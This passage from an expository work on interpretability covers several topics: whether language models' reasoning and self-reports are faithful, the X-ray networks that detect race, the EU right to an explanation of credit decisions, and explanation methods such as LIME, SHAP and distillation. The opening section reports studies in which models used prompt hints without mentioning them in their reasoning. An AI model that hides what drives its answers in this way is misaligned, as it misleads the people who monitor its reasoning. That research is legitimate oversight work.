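*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises the wider evidence. In several studies, researchers put a hint in the prompt and found that models often used it without mentioning it in their reasoning. Boppana and colleagues reported in 2026 that reasoning can be "performative", meaning that a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. Other studies found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. This helps people who monitor models on hard tasks, but it also means that written reasoning about an easy problem, such as 36 + 59, deserves less trust than the problem's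 simplicity suggests.

### Training models to describe themselves

A model's description of itself can be true by luck. A model that happened to add the way children do would have given an accurate account of 36 + 59 just by repeating its training text. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore requires an introspective description both to match what the model does and to arise from the process it describes.

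The paper reports that the match can improve without training in self-description. As a model learned a decision task, its performance rose moderately to 0.92, while the faithfulness of its descriptions rose sharply to 0.83. This meets only the first condition. To check the second, the researchers compared the internal mechanisms behind the decisions with those behind the descriptions.

Other researchers train models to explain themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models learned to give explanations that agree with the results of interpretability methods. The paper finds evidence that the models drew on privileged access to their own mechanisms, information that an outside observer of their behaviour would lack. But this training can teach a model to repeat an interpretability method's mistakes. If researchers had trained the small addition network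 to describe itself as a clock, they might have taught it an error about its middle step.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) deals with models' descriptions of their behaviour rather than of their mechanisms. Training a model to explain itself can change its behaviour, which makes the explanations it trains on out of date. The model's own explanations still followed its new behaviour more closely than the outdated ones it had learned from, which is hard to explain as mere imitation. However, a model could predict its own answers well without having any information about the steps that lead to them, just as a person can predict a calculator's answers without knowing how it adds.

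### Which representations a model can report

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, investigates which of a model's internal representations it can put into words. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model produces then or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate the average

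J = E[∂h_final/∂h_ℓ]

over many positions in a thousand texts, where h_ℓ stands for the activations at that layer and h_final for those at the last layer. Multiplying a set of activations by J and then by the model's output weights gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The words with the highest scores are those that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say. Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to mention something from its effect in one sentence.

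Each word therefore has its own direction in the activations. The researchers call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. They split the representation of each of various concepts into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part typically contained only 6 to 7% of the variance.

They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced the representation of its choice with that of another item. When they swapped only the inside part, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the outside part and scaled the change to the same size. The model's ability to report its choice therefore depended mainly on a small part of the representation.

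The researchers defined the lens by its effect on words, so some connection between the lens and speech is inevitable. More surprisingly, the model also uses the J-space for reasoning it doesn't write down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model represents "spider" without saying it. When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In Claude Opus 4.5, the lens showed the result of each step of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in order: 21, 42 and 49.

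Much of what a model does bypasses this space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed its most active contents, the model still wrote fluently and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning almost completely failed. In another test, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish text. The model then named the language as French but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the text.

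These results suggest that the model may have given a mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59 because the rough-size and last-digit paths are automatic processing that it can't report. The lens can show that a model has reached 21, but not how it added 4 and 17. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and their evidence on numbers is ambiguous. Swaps of number words often failed, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens doesn't capture them well. The lens assigns directions only to single tokens, and many concepts take more than one.

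Asking a model about its processing can also change what it represents. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed length, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the number directions didn't affect the breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer. A correct answer shows that the model can put the information into a form it can report, but not that it used that form when it broke the lines.

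## The X-ray models that detect a patient's race

Neural networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, a task that radiologists generally consider almost impossible. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed this with several kinds of scan in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, but they couldn't determine which property of the images the networks used.

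The result caused concern because similar networks diagnose disease. By May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. If a diagnostic network can detect race, race might affect its diagnoses, though the network could also contain that information without using it. If race did affect a diagnosis, a doctor looking at the same image would have no way of noticing.

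Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal category that depends on how people identify themselves and how others see them. They don't equate it with genetic ancestry. An X-ray can't show this category directly, so the networks must detect something correlated with it.

### Race detection across hospitals and scans

Gichoya and colleagues trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans. They used about 680,000 chest X-rays of about 209,000 patients, from the public collections MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and a private one at Emory University, along with smaller collections of other scans. They then tested the networks on new patients, in some cases from other hospitals.

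The table shows the AUC, or area under the curve, that the researchers measured for identifying Black patients. It is the chance that a network gives a higher score for "Black" to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Scan | Same collection as in training | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
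| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.92 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 or 0.91 (the article gives both) | – |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | – |

The results on other collections matter most, because a network that had only learned a quirk of one hospital should do much worse elsewhere. These results don't rule out quirks that many hospitals share.

### Body build, disease, bone and blur

Differences in patients' age, sex, disease and body build predicted race much less accurately than the X-rays did. A classifier that combined all four reached an AUC of 0.65, while networks given the X-rays exceeded 0.95. Body-mass index alone reached only 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the chest X-rays reached at most 0.61. For mammograms, breast density and age together also reached 0.61. Networks also detected race in patients whose X-rays showed no disease.

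Bone density was another possible explanation, since earlier studies had found higher average density in Black patients. Bone is among the brightest parts of an X-ray, so Gichoya and colleagues cut off the brightest values. The AUC for Black patients was still about 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert, although some information about bone may have remained in the images.

These tests show that no single factor fully explains the result, but many small differences could add up. Body-mass index, for instance, doesn't capture how tissue is distributed, which an X-ray shows. Disease may also matter more than the diagnoses suggest. When the researchers trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75, though balancing a dataset often means discarding images, which could explain part of the drop.

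Gichoya and colleagues then degraded the images. They blurred some with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps broad changes in brightness. Networks trained on these images did well until the blurring was severe. The team also used a high-pass filter, which removes broad shapes and keeps fine detail. Networks trained on those images still detected race when the team's radiologists could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. In separate tests, the AUC was 0.74 to 0.80 on images with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones. The networks did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels.

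The information was also spread across the image. The researchers divided the X-rays into nine patches, and removing any one of them made little difference. In most cases the model could identify race almost as well from a single patch as from the whole image. They concluded that developers probably can't make a network "colorblind" by deleting the features that reveal race, because nobody can isolate them.

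### What a saliency map shows

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The simplest version calculates the slope of one logit z with respect to each pixel xᵢ and displays its size:

sᵢ = |∂z/∂xᵢ|

In the small shape classifier from the first section, a left bar activates unit A but not unit B, and the left-bar logit is twice A's activation. The slopes for the four pixels are therefore 0, −2, 4 and 2. The map is brightest at the bottom-left pixel and blank at the top-left one, which the network doesn't use.

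For race, the maps didn't consistently highlight any region of the body. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the highlighted regions, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above, so the rest of the image also contained usable information.

Even a clearer map would not have shown which property of the image the model used. In the shape classifier, a pixel's only property is its brightness, so knowing which pixels matter is nearly enough to explain the output. A collarbone in an X-ray has a density, a shape and an angle, and its appearance also depends on the machine's contrast setting. Any of these could make the slope large at the same spot. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one property, hold the others fixed and see whether the output changes.

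Some saliency maps depend little on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't be showing what the network learned. According to a 2024 review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, the mapping methods that failed include guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. A companion test compares a network trained on the correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels.

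*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the check depends on the pictures and the task. If a picture contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that outline it. The researchers therefore put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed the check, because it highlighted the right object for each trained network and gave a different map for a random one. The researchers could run this test because they knew which object determined the label, but nobody knows what a correct map should highlight when a model detects race in an X-ray.

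*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) nevertheless uses such maps to look for shortcuts that people can't see. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data but isn't a sign of the disease. In earlier work, the same group compared maps for Alzheimer's disease with maps for sex and race in brain scans, and concluded from their alignment that the disease classifiers used demographic shortcuts. Alignment is a reason to suspect a shortcut, but two networks can also use different properties of the same region.

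### Traces of how hospitals take X-rays

The way hospitals take and process X-rays partly explains how the models can detect a patient's race. Lotter reported in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) that these factors affect race detection, and that compensating for them reduces a known bias in diagnosis.

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) identifies the view, or the direction of the X-ray beam through the body, as one important factor. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, so the beam enters from behind. For patients too ill to stand, staff often bring a portable machine to the bed, and the beam enters from the front. If one racial group has more bedside X-rays than another, the view is a clue to race even when the patients' anatomy is the same.

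Gichoya and colleagues had considered this kind of explanation unlikely because all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert had their X-rays taken in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". Lotter's result casts doubt on that presumption. The networks could also detect race when all the images came from one type of equipment, but that doesn't rule out the explanation, because staff can vary the position and settings on a single machine.

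Technical settings would also help explain why the information seemed to be everywhere in an image, since a change in contrast affects every patch. Sutariya and Petersen cite a study in which Burns and colleagues predicted race from only the number of pixels at each level of grey. These counts discard all anatomical structure, though differences in the body can also change them.

Ultrasound results also suggest that models predict race from indirect cues. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart videos, including videos from another institution. Their race predictions were less accurate and didn't generalize well. The networks seemed to predict race from characteristics that are more common in some racial groups than in others.

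*RadDiff* (2026) describes differences between sets of X-rays in ordinary language. Its researchers trained a race classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, selected the White and Asian patients it classified with more than 95% confidence, and compared the two sets. They attribute race prediction largely to non-biological causes. Such descriptions are a good source of hypotheses, but they don't show which differences the classifier used. It is still unclear how much of the near-perfect detection in chest X-rays comes from technical factors.

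### Probes and interventions

The networks in the 2022 study could detect race because Gichoya and colleagues had trained them to. The researchers also wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes", but they based this on earlier reports of unequal performance and didn't test it themselves.

To find out whether a diagnostic network encodes race at all, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the network's activations. They first train the network on diseases and freeze its weights. Then they record the activations h for each patient and fit a vector w and a constant b so that

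p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

predicts whether the patient belongs to a given group. If the probe beats guessing on new patients, the activations contain information about race.

Sutariya and Petersen trained a disease classifier on MIMIC-CXR and found that a race classifier attached to its frozen activations reached an AUC of 0.64, far below the 0.94 to 0.97 of networks trained to detect race in the same collection. The disease classifier had kept only a little of the available information about race, or had stored it in a form that was hard to extract.

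Foundation models, which developers train on broad data for reuse in many tasks, seem to retain more information about race. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested one on 127,118 X-rays from CheXpert. Its features differed between racial groups more clearly than those of a network trained on a single disease. In other work by Glocker's group, diagnostic networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. The photograph network can't have learned to use race for diagnosis, so successfully probing a diagnostic network for race is weak evidence that it uses race to diagnose.

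A network's activations can contain information that has no effect on its output. Suppose the shape classifier had a third hidden unit that copied the brightness of the top-left pixel, and the weights from this unit to all three outputs were zero. A probe could read the pixel's brightness perfectly from the activations, but changing the unit would never change the answer.

An intervention tests for use by making such a change. If u is the direction in which race is encoded, scaled to length 1, researchers can remove it from the activations,

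h′ = h − (u·h)u

then run the rest of the network and see whether its diagnoses change. Removing the key frequencies from the addition network was a test of this kind. Race is harder, because the same direction may also carry information about age or illness, and a changed diagnosis could be due to either. An unchanged diagnosis isn't conclusive if the network also encodes race in other directions.

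### Encoded race and unequal errors

In 2021 Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that AI models wrongly classified some groups of patients, including Black patients, as healthy more often than others. Such an error can leave a sick patient untreated. Sutariya and Petersen note, however, that these differences tend to disappear when researchers account for age, sex and how common each disease is in each group.

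According to MIT, a 2024 study in Nature Medicine found that the models that best predicted demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic performance between groups. The researchers suggested that the models may use demographic shortcuts. That is plausible, but models that encode more about race may also differ in other ways that affect their errors.

Sutariya and Petersen's experiment shows how weak the connection can be. They altered the X-rays in three ways, trained disease classifiers on each version, and tested the classifiers on CheXpert, a dataset not used in their training.

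| Images | AUC for race (probe) | AUC for disease | Average gap in disease AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Everything beyond the lungs and a margin blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Local contrast adjusted | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which reduced the encoding of race with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy. But blacking out the surroundings reduced the encoding more and didn't narrow the gap, while adjusting the contrast narrowed the gap without reducing the encoding. On new patients from MIMIC-CXR, cropping didn't narrow the gap either. The table has only four conditions and the differences are small, so it isn't enough to determine whether race affected the diagnoses, but it gives little support to the idea that less encoding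 means fairer results.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 299 chest X-ray models and found no significant racial difference in AUC in any of them. But the false positive rate, the share of patients without a condition whom a model classifies as having it, differed significantly by race in 259 models on MIMIC-CXR and 140 on CheXpert. The paper traced this inequality to a later stage, the use of one decision threshold for everyone.

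The AUC can miss such a difference because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. Suppose four healthy patients in one group get scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and three sick ones get 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. In another group, every score is 0.15 higher. The ranking is perfect within both groups, so each has an AUC of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the first group has no false positives, but one healthy patient in the second group scores 0.55 and gets a false diagnosis.

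Changing the training data did little to remove the difference in scores. The difference was significant in 75 of 78 models whose encoders had trained on racially balanced data. Encoders also learned from written X-ray reports, and the median difference was 0.092 when the reports left out demographic terms and 0.102 when they named the patient's race, sex and age band. A shift in scores could come from encoded race, differences in illness, or differences in how staff took the images.

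*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (November 2026), a study of privacy, gives another reason for caution about comparisons between models. Probes predicted race from three image encoders with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.78. The encoder with the strongest demographic encoding also leaked the most private information. Within each encoder, however, patients whose demographics were more strongly encoded were no more vulnerable to leakage. On CheXpert, none of the 72 correlations exceeded 0.035 in magnitude. Leaked data and wrong diagnoses are different harms, but a pattern across a few models can likewise suggest a cause of misdiagnosis that data on individual patients don't support.

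### Sullivan and Beisbart on what limits understanding

Philosophers disagree about whether opacity is the main obstacle to learning about the world from a neural network. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world is a greater obstacle, and calls this lack link uncertainty. Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

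- One identifies skin cancer from pictures of moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding.
- Another predicts diseases from medical records. It partly tracks earlier doctors' decisions to order tests, so its link to the causes of disease is less certain.
- The third predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

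The race detectors most resemble the third network. Lotter's work on image acquisition is outside evidence against taking their accuracy as a sign of a deep biological difference. The work also helped people understand why X-rays reveal race, even though no one decoded the networks' weights, as Sullivan's argument would lead us to expect.

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart replies that strong evidence for the link isn't enough. A network may reliably track a real correlation without anyone knowing whether it contains an explanation of that correlation, or what the explanation is. The race detectors were in this position in 2022. They worked at several hospitals, so the correlation was real, but Gichoya and colleagues couldn't say which property of the images produced it. Beisbart adds that a network must use an explanatory variable, not just contain it, and points to methods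 that test this by switching off parts of the network.

Sullivan could answer that the link includes whether a network's cues are the real causes, but researchers can't check that without knowing what the cues are. Sullivan accepts that researchers need some general knowledge of how a network works and expects saliency maps to provide enough of it. The maps didn't do so for race in X-rays, so opacity was a greater obstacle here than in Sullivan's mole example.

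Beisbart also describes a way to study a network without detailed knowledge of its internals, by running it on many inputs and seeing which changes affect the result. The filtering experiments were similar, except that they involved retraining the networks for each kind of image. The method identifies a cause only if changing one factor leaves the other causes unchanged. Cropping an X-ray doesn't meet this condition, because it can remove shoulders, arms and printed markers at once.

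Sullivan's argument is about what people can learn about the world from a network, and it grants that opacity can prevent them from understanding the network itself. Whether race affected a patient's diagnosis is a question about the network. Better evidence on how hospital staff take X-rays can suggest what to test, but someone still has to test the network that the hospital used.

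## The credit score that had to be explained

Some automated decisions come with a legal right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had rated the customer's credit as too weak. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out what someone in this position has a right to know. The judgment calls the customer CK.

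Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the check, had told CK little beyond a score and the statement that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the check, and the company went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret. It lost in 2019 but disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

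CK then took the city to court. The judges in Vienna saw clear signs that the company's information was wrong as well as incomplete. It showed CK with very good credit, but the actual check had rated CK as unable to pay €10 a month. The court's expert thought CK needed at least the personal data behind the score, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To check this information, CK would also need a list of scores from the same formula for the six months before and after. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this information EU law entitled CK to.

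### What the Court required

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, because people need it to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

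According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. One suitable way to explain this may be to tell them how far the result would have changed if their data had been different.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The law firm A&O Shearman explains in *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* that national law can't set such a rule, because each case needs its own assessment.

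The expert's list of factors, values and ranges suggests that the score came from a points formula that a specialist could have followed. Secrecy and perhaps a lack of technical knowledge kept CK from understanding it. These are the two causes of opacity that disclosure and education can remedy. Under the ruling, CK would have had the same right if the score had come from a neural network, but the company itself might not have known the procedure in terms that anyone could follow.

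### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), people can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

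Article 86 now formally applies. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed some parts of the Act. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) does not list Article 86 among them, but it delays the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk until 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 against a lender before then.

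The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already in use on that date unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi and its partners warn that the exemption encourages companies to launch systems before the cutoff date.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right, so it will probably remain secondary to the GDPR, according to a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc. It could matter most when a person makes the final decision using an AI system's output, since the GDPR right covers fully automated decisions. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

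### A loan decision by a small network

Suppose a lender uses a network with two inputs: monthly income i, in thousands of euros, and monthly repayments on existing debts r, in hundreds of euros. One hidden unit passes on the income. The other activates when repayments are high for the applicant's income:

B = max(0, 2r − i − 3)

The logit for approval is z = i − 2B − 1, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^−z). The lender approves a loan when the probability is at least 0.5. The table shows the network's probabilities for twelve applicants.

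| Monthly income | Repays €100 | Repays €200 | Repays €300 | Repays €400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| €3,000 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| €4,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Eva earns €2,000 and repays €300. For her, B is 1 and z is −1, so the probability is 0.27 and the lender refuses the loan. A person can read the reason from this small network's formula, but a lender with a full-sized network needs another way to explain its decision.

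### Feature scores for one decision

One option is to give each input a score for its part in the decision, much as a saliency map does for pixels. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, slightly varies the applicant's data, runs the network on each variation and fits a simple model to the results. If f is the network, g the simple model and xₖ the variations, it minimises

Σₖ πₖ (f(xₖ) − g(xₖ))²

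plus a penalty that keeps g simple. The weight πₖ is larger for variations closer to the applicant. Close to Eva, the hidden unit B stays active and the fitted model for the logit is

g = 3i − 4r + 5

Another €1,000 of income would add 3 to the logit, and another €100 of repayments would subtract 4. If applicants typically differ by about these amounts, repayments look like the more important factor. But if the variations include repayments below €250, where B switches off, the fitted slope for repayments is smaller. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) points out the further limitation that every region of interest needs its own simple model.

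Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here they divide the difference between the applicant's logit and that of a comparison case. We start from the comparison case, change the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time and record how much each change moves the logit. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders.

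Suppose the comparison is an applicant who earns €4,000 and repays €100, with a logit of 3. Eva's logit is −1, so there is a difference of −4 to divide:

- If income changes first, the logit falls from 3 to 1. Changing repayments then lowers it to −1. Each input contributes −2.
- If repayments change first, the logit stays at 3, because an income of €4,000 easily supports them. Changing income then lowers it to −1. Income contributes −4 and repayments contribute 0.

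The averages are −3 for income and −1 for repayments, so income now looks three times as important as repayments. Both calculations are correct, but LIME measures the effect of small changes near Eva, while Shapley values divide up the difference between her score and a particular comparison score. If we compare Eva with someone who also earns €2,000 but repays only €100, Shapley values attribute the whole difference to repayments.

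With n inputs, an exact calculation needs the network's output for 2ⁿ combinations of old and new values. For 20 inputs, that is over a million combinations, so tools such as SHAP usually approximate the calculation.

### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Eva would have got the loan with repayments of €275 instead of €300, or with an income of about €2,333 instead of €2,000. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions without looking inside the model. The CJEU's suggestion closely matches their proposal.

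The lender, or an authority with access to the network, can also easily check a counterfactual by entering the changed data and seeing whether the decision changes. This makes counterfactuals more reliable than feature scores, which have no such simple test.

A counterfactual still reveals only a small part of the procedure. Eva learns where the boundary lies in two directions, but not that the network weighs repayments against income. With hundreds of inputs, there may be thousands of true counterfactuals, and the lender chooses which ones to disclose. The applicant can't act on some of them, such as being ten years older, but these might reveal discrimination.

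### How often the methods disagree

The loan example is not unusual. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for a 2022 study, and 21 of them had seen explanation methods disagree in their own work. The researchers also compared several methods, including LIME and SHAP, and found that they often disagreed about the same prediction. People tended to resolve these disagreements with rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

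Counterfactual methods also give conflicting explanations. Dieter Brughmans, Lissa Melis and David Martens compared 12 methods on 40 datasets in a study published in 2024. They concluded from more than 192,000 explanations that disagreement was alarmingly high, and that someone choosing among several methods could often include or leave out a particular feature. A lender could avoid mentioning an embarrassing factor without making a false statement.

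Two counterfactuals can differ and both be true, as Eva's are, so the problem is choosing which to report. When feature scores rank the inputs differently, a person who doesn't know the neighbourhood or the comparison case can't tell what either ranking means. Agreement between two methods wouldn't prove them right either, since they can share a faulty assumption.

### A tree trained on the network's soft targets

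The third option uses dark knowledge to reduce opacity. The lender distils the network into a model that people can read, such as a decision tree, which consists of a short series of questions about the applicant.

The teacher's output for a yes-or-no decision shows how close the decision was. It can't show which wrong answers are more alike, because there is only one wrong answer. For example, the network refuses two applicants who earn €2,000, giving one a 0.27 probability of a yes and the other 0.01. Soft targets show that the first applicant was closer to a yes, whereas hard targets would treat the two alike.

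A standard tree-building algorithm chooses each question to reduce the squared error as much as possible. When it learns from the twelve probabilities in the table and may ask two questions per applicant, it produces this tree:

| Repayments | Income | Average soft target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €350 | Up to €2,500 | 0.58 | Approve |
| Up to €350 | Above €2,500 | 0.92 | Approve |
| Above €350 | Up to €3,500 | 0.06 | Refuse |
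| Above €350 | Above €3,500 | 0.73 | Approve |

The tree makes the same decision as the network for eleven of the twelve applicants. The exception is Eva, whom the tree puts in the first group with two applicants whose repayments are lower.

If the lender replaces the network with the tree, Eva gets the loan, and the table describes the whole procedure accurately. If the network still decides and the tree only explains its decisions, the lender can't give Eva a reason for refusing her, because the tree would have approved the loan.

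An explanation can be false even when both models reach the same decision. Both refuse the applicant who earns €2,000 and repays €400. According to the tree, the loan would be approved if repayments fell to €350. The network would still refuse at €350, with an output probability of 0.05, and would approve only at €275 or less. Someone who trusted the explanation could pay off part of a debt and be refused again.

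A copy can therefore agree closely with the network and still give unfaithful reasons. Agreement measures how often their answers match on a set of cases, but a reason also implies what the network would answer if the case were different. The lender could test a reason from the tree by changing the applicant's data and running the network again, but that is a search for a counterfactual, which the lender could do without the tree.

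### Soft decision trees for digits and games

Frosst and Hinton intended the tree to replace the network. They thought it wise to stop trying to explain a network through its hidden units, and instead trained a tree that imitates the network's outputs but works differently. Ordinary trees are easy to follow but tend to overfit, because each question lower in the tree is based on only a small part of the training data.

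Their soft decision tree can be trained by gradient descent. At each branching point, a filter assigns a weight to every input. With x as the input, w as the filter and c as a bias, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−β(w·x + c))

A larger β makes the choice more decisive. Each end point, or leaf, has a fixed set of class probabilities. The tree uses the leaf that the input is most likely to reach, so the filters along that one path explain the answer. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but the explanation would have to include every filter in the tree.

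The table gives the percentage of test cases each model got right. Frosst and Hinton don't report how often the tree and its teacher network agreed, but the accuracies limit the possible range. For the digits, the tree was wrong on 3.24% of images and the network on 0.79%, so they disagreed on between 2.45% (the difference) and 4.03% (the sum).

| Task | Tree, original labels | Tree, with soft targets | Teacher | Limits on agreement |
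|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.45 | 96.76 | 99.21 | 96.0–97.5 |
| Printed letters, from numerical measurements | 78.0 | 81.0 | 95.9 | 76.9–85.1 |
| Outcome of Connect Four games | 78.63 | 80.60 | not given | – |

Soft targets closed about half the accuracy gap between the tree and the network for digits, but only a sixth for letters. The letter tree would be a poor explanation of the network because the two disagree on at least one letter in seven. If the tree replaced the network, its explanations would match its own decisions, but it would be much less accurate.

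The filters can also be informative. One that separates 3s from 8s detects ink in the two places where strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In the Connect Four tree, the first filter separates games played near the edges of the board from those played in the centre.

But the digit tree is less readable than the word "tree" suggests. It has a depth of 8, so each path has eight filters of 784 weights, or 6,272 weights in total. People can view the filters as pictures because the inputs are pixels. With loan data, each question would be a weighted sum of every fact about the applicant, and eight such sums may be no easier for a customer to understand than the formula that the CJEU rejected.

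### Fraud detection at a French bank

Biehler, Guermazi and Starck used ordinary decision trees, in which each question concerns one fact, in *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022). They work at BPCE, a large French banking group, where regulation favours models that managers can explain. Their main test was detecting card fraud in about a million payments to one online retailer, of which 0.07% were fraudulent.

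They scored models from 0 to 1 by combining the share of fraudulent money a model caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. The network scored 0.412. A tree's depth is the number of questions on its longest path, and trees of different depths scored as follows.

| Depth | Plain tree | Tree with extra copies of fraud cases | Tree with soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.301 | 0.398 | 0.404 |
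| 7 | 0.260 | 0.337 | 0.407 |
| 10 | 0.251 | 0.263 | 0.408 |

A tree of depth 4, which classifies each case with at most four questions, nearly matched the network. But most of the improvement at that depth didn't require a teacher, because a plain tree trained with extra fraud cases did almost as well. The data contained only about 700 frauds, so a difference as small as 0.006 could easily be chance. Soft targets had a clearer advantage in deeper trees, which otherwise overfitted. But deeper trees are harder to read, since one of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves.

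Biehler and colleagues don't report how often the tree and the network agree either, and here the scores don't usefully limit how often they could disagree. The two could have nearly equal scores while flagging different payments. Student models often disagree with teachers of the same design on hard image tasks, so it would be risky to assume that a tree matches its teacher case by case.

The bank also tried to predict how much of a loan it would lose if a customer defaulted. It had data on 890,000 defaulted contracts and used a network to estimate the loss on contracts that had not defaulted. A tree of depth 4 trained with some of these estimates came within 0.1 of the true loss in 57% of cases, compared with 37% for a plain tree. But the average squared error hardly changed, because the new tree also made slightly more large errors.

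### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person usually can't tell.

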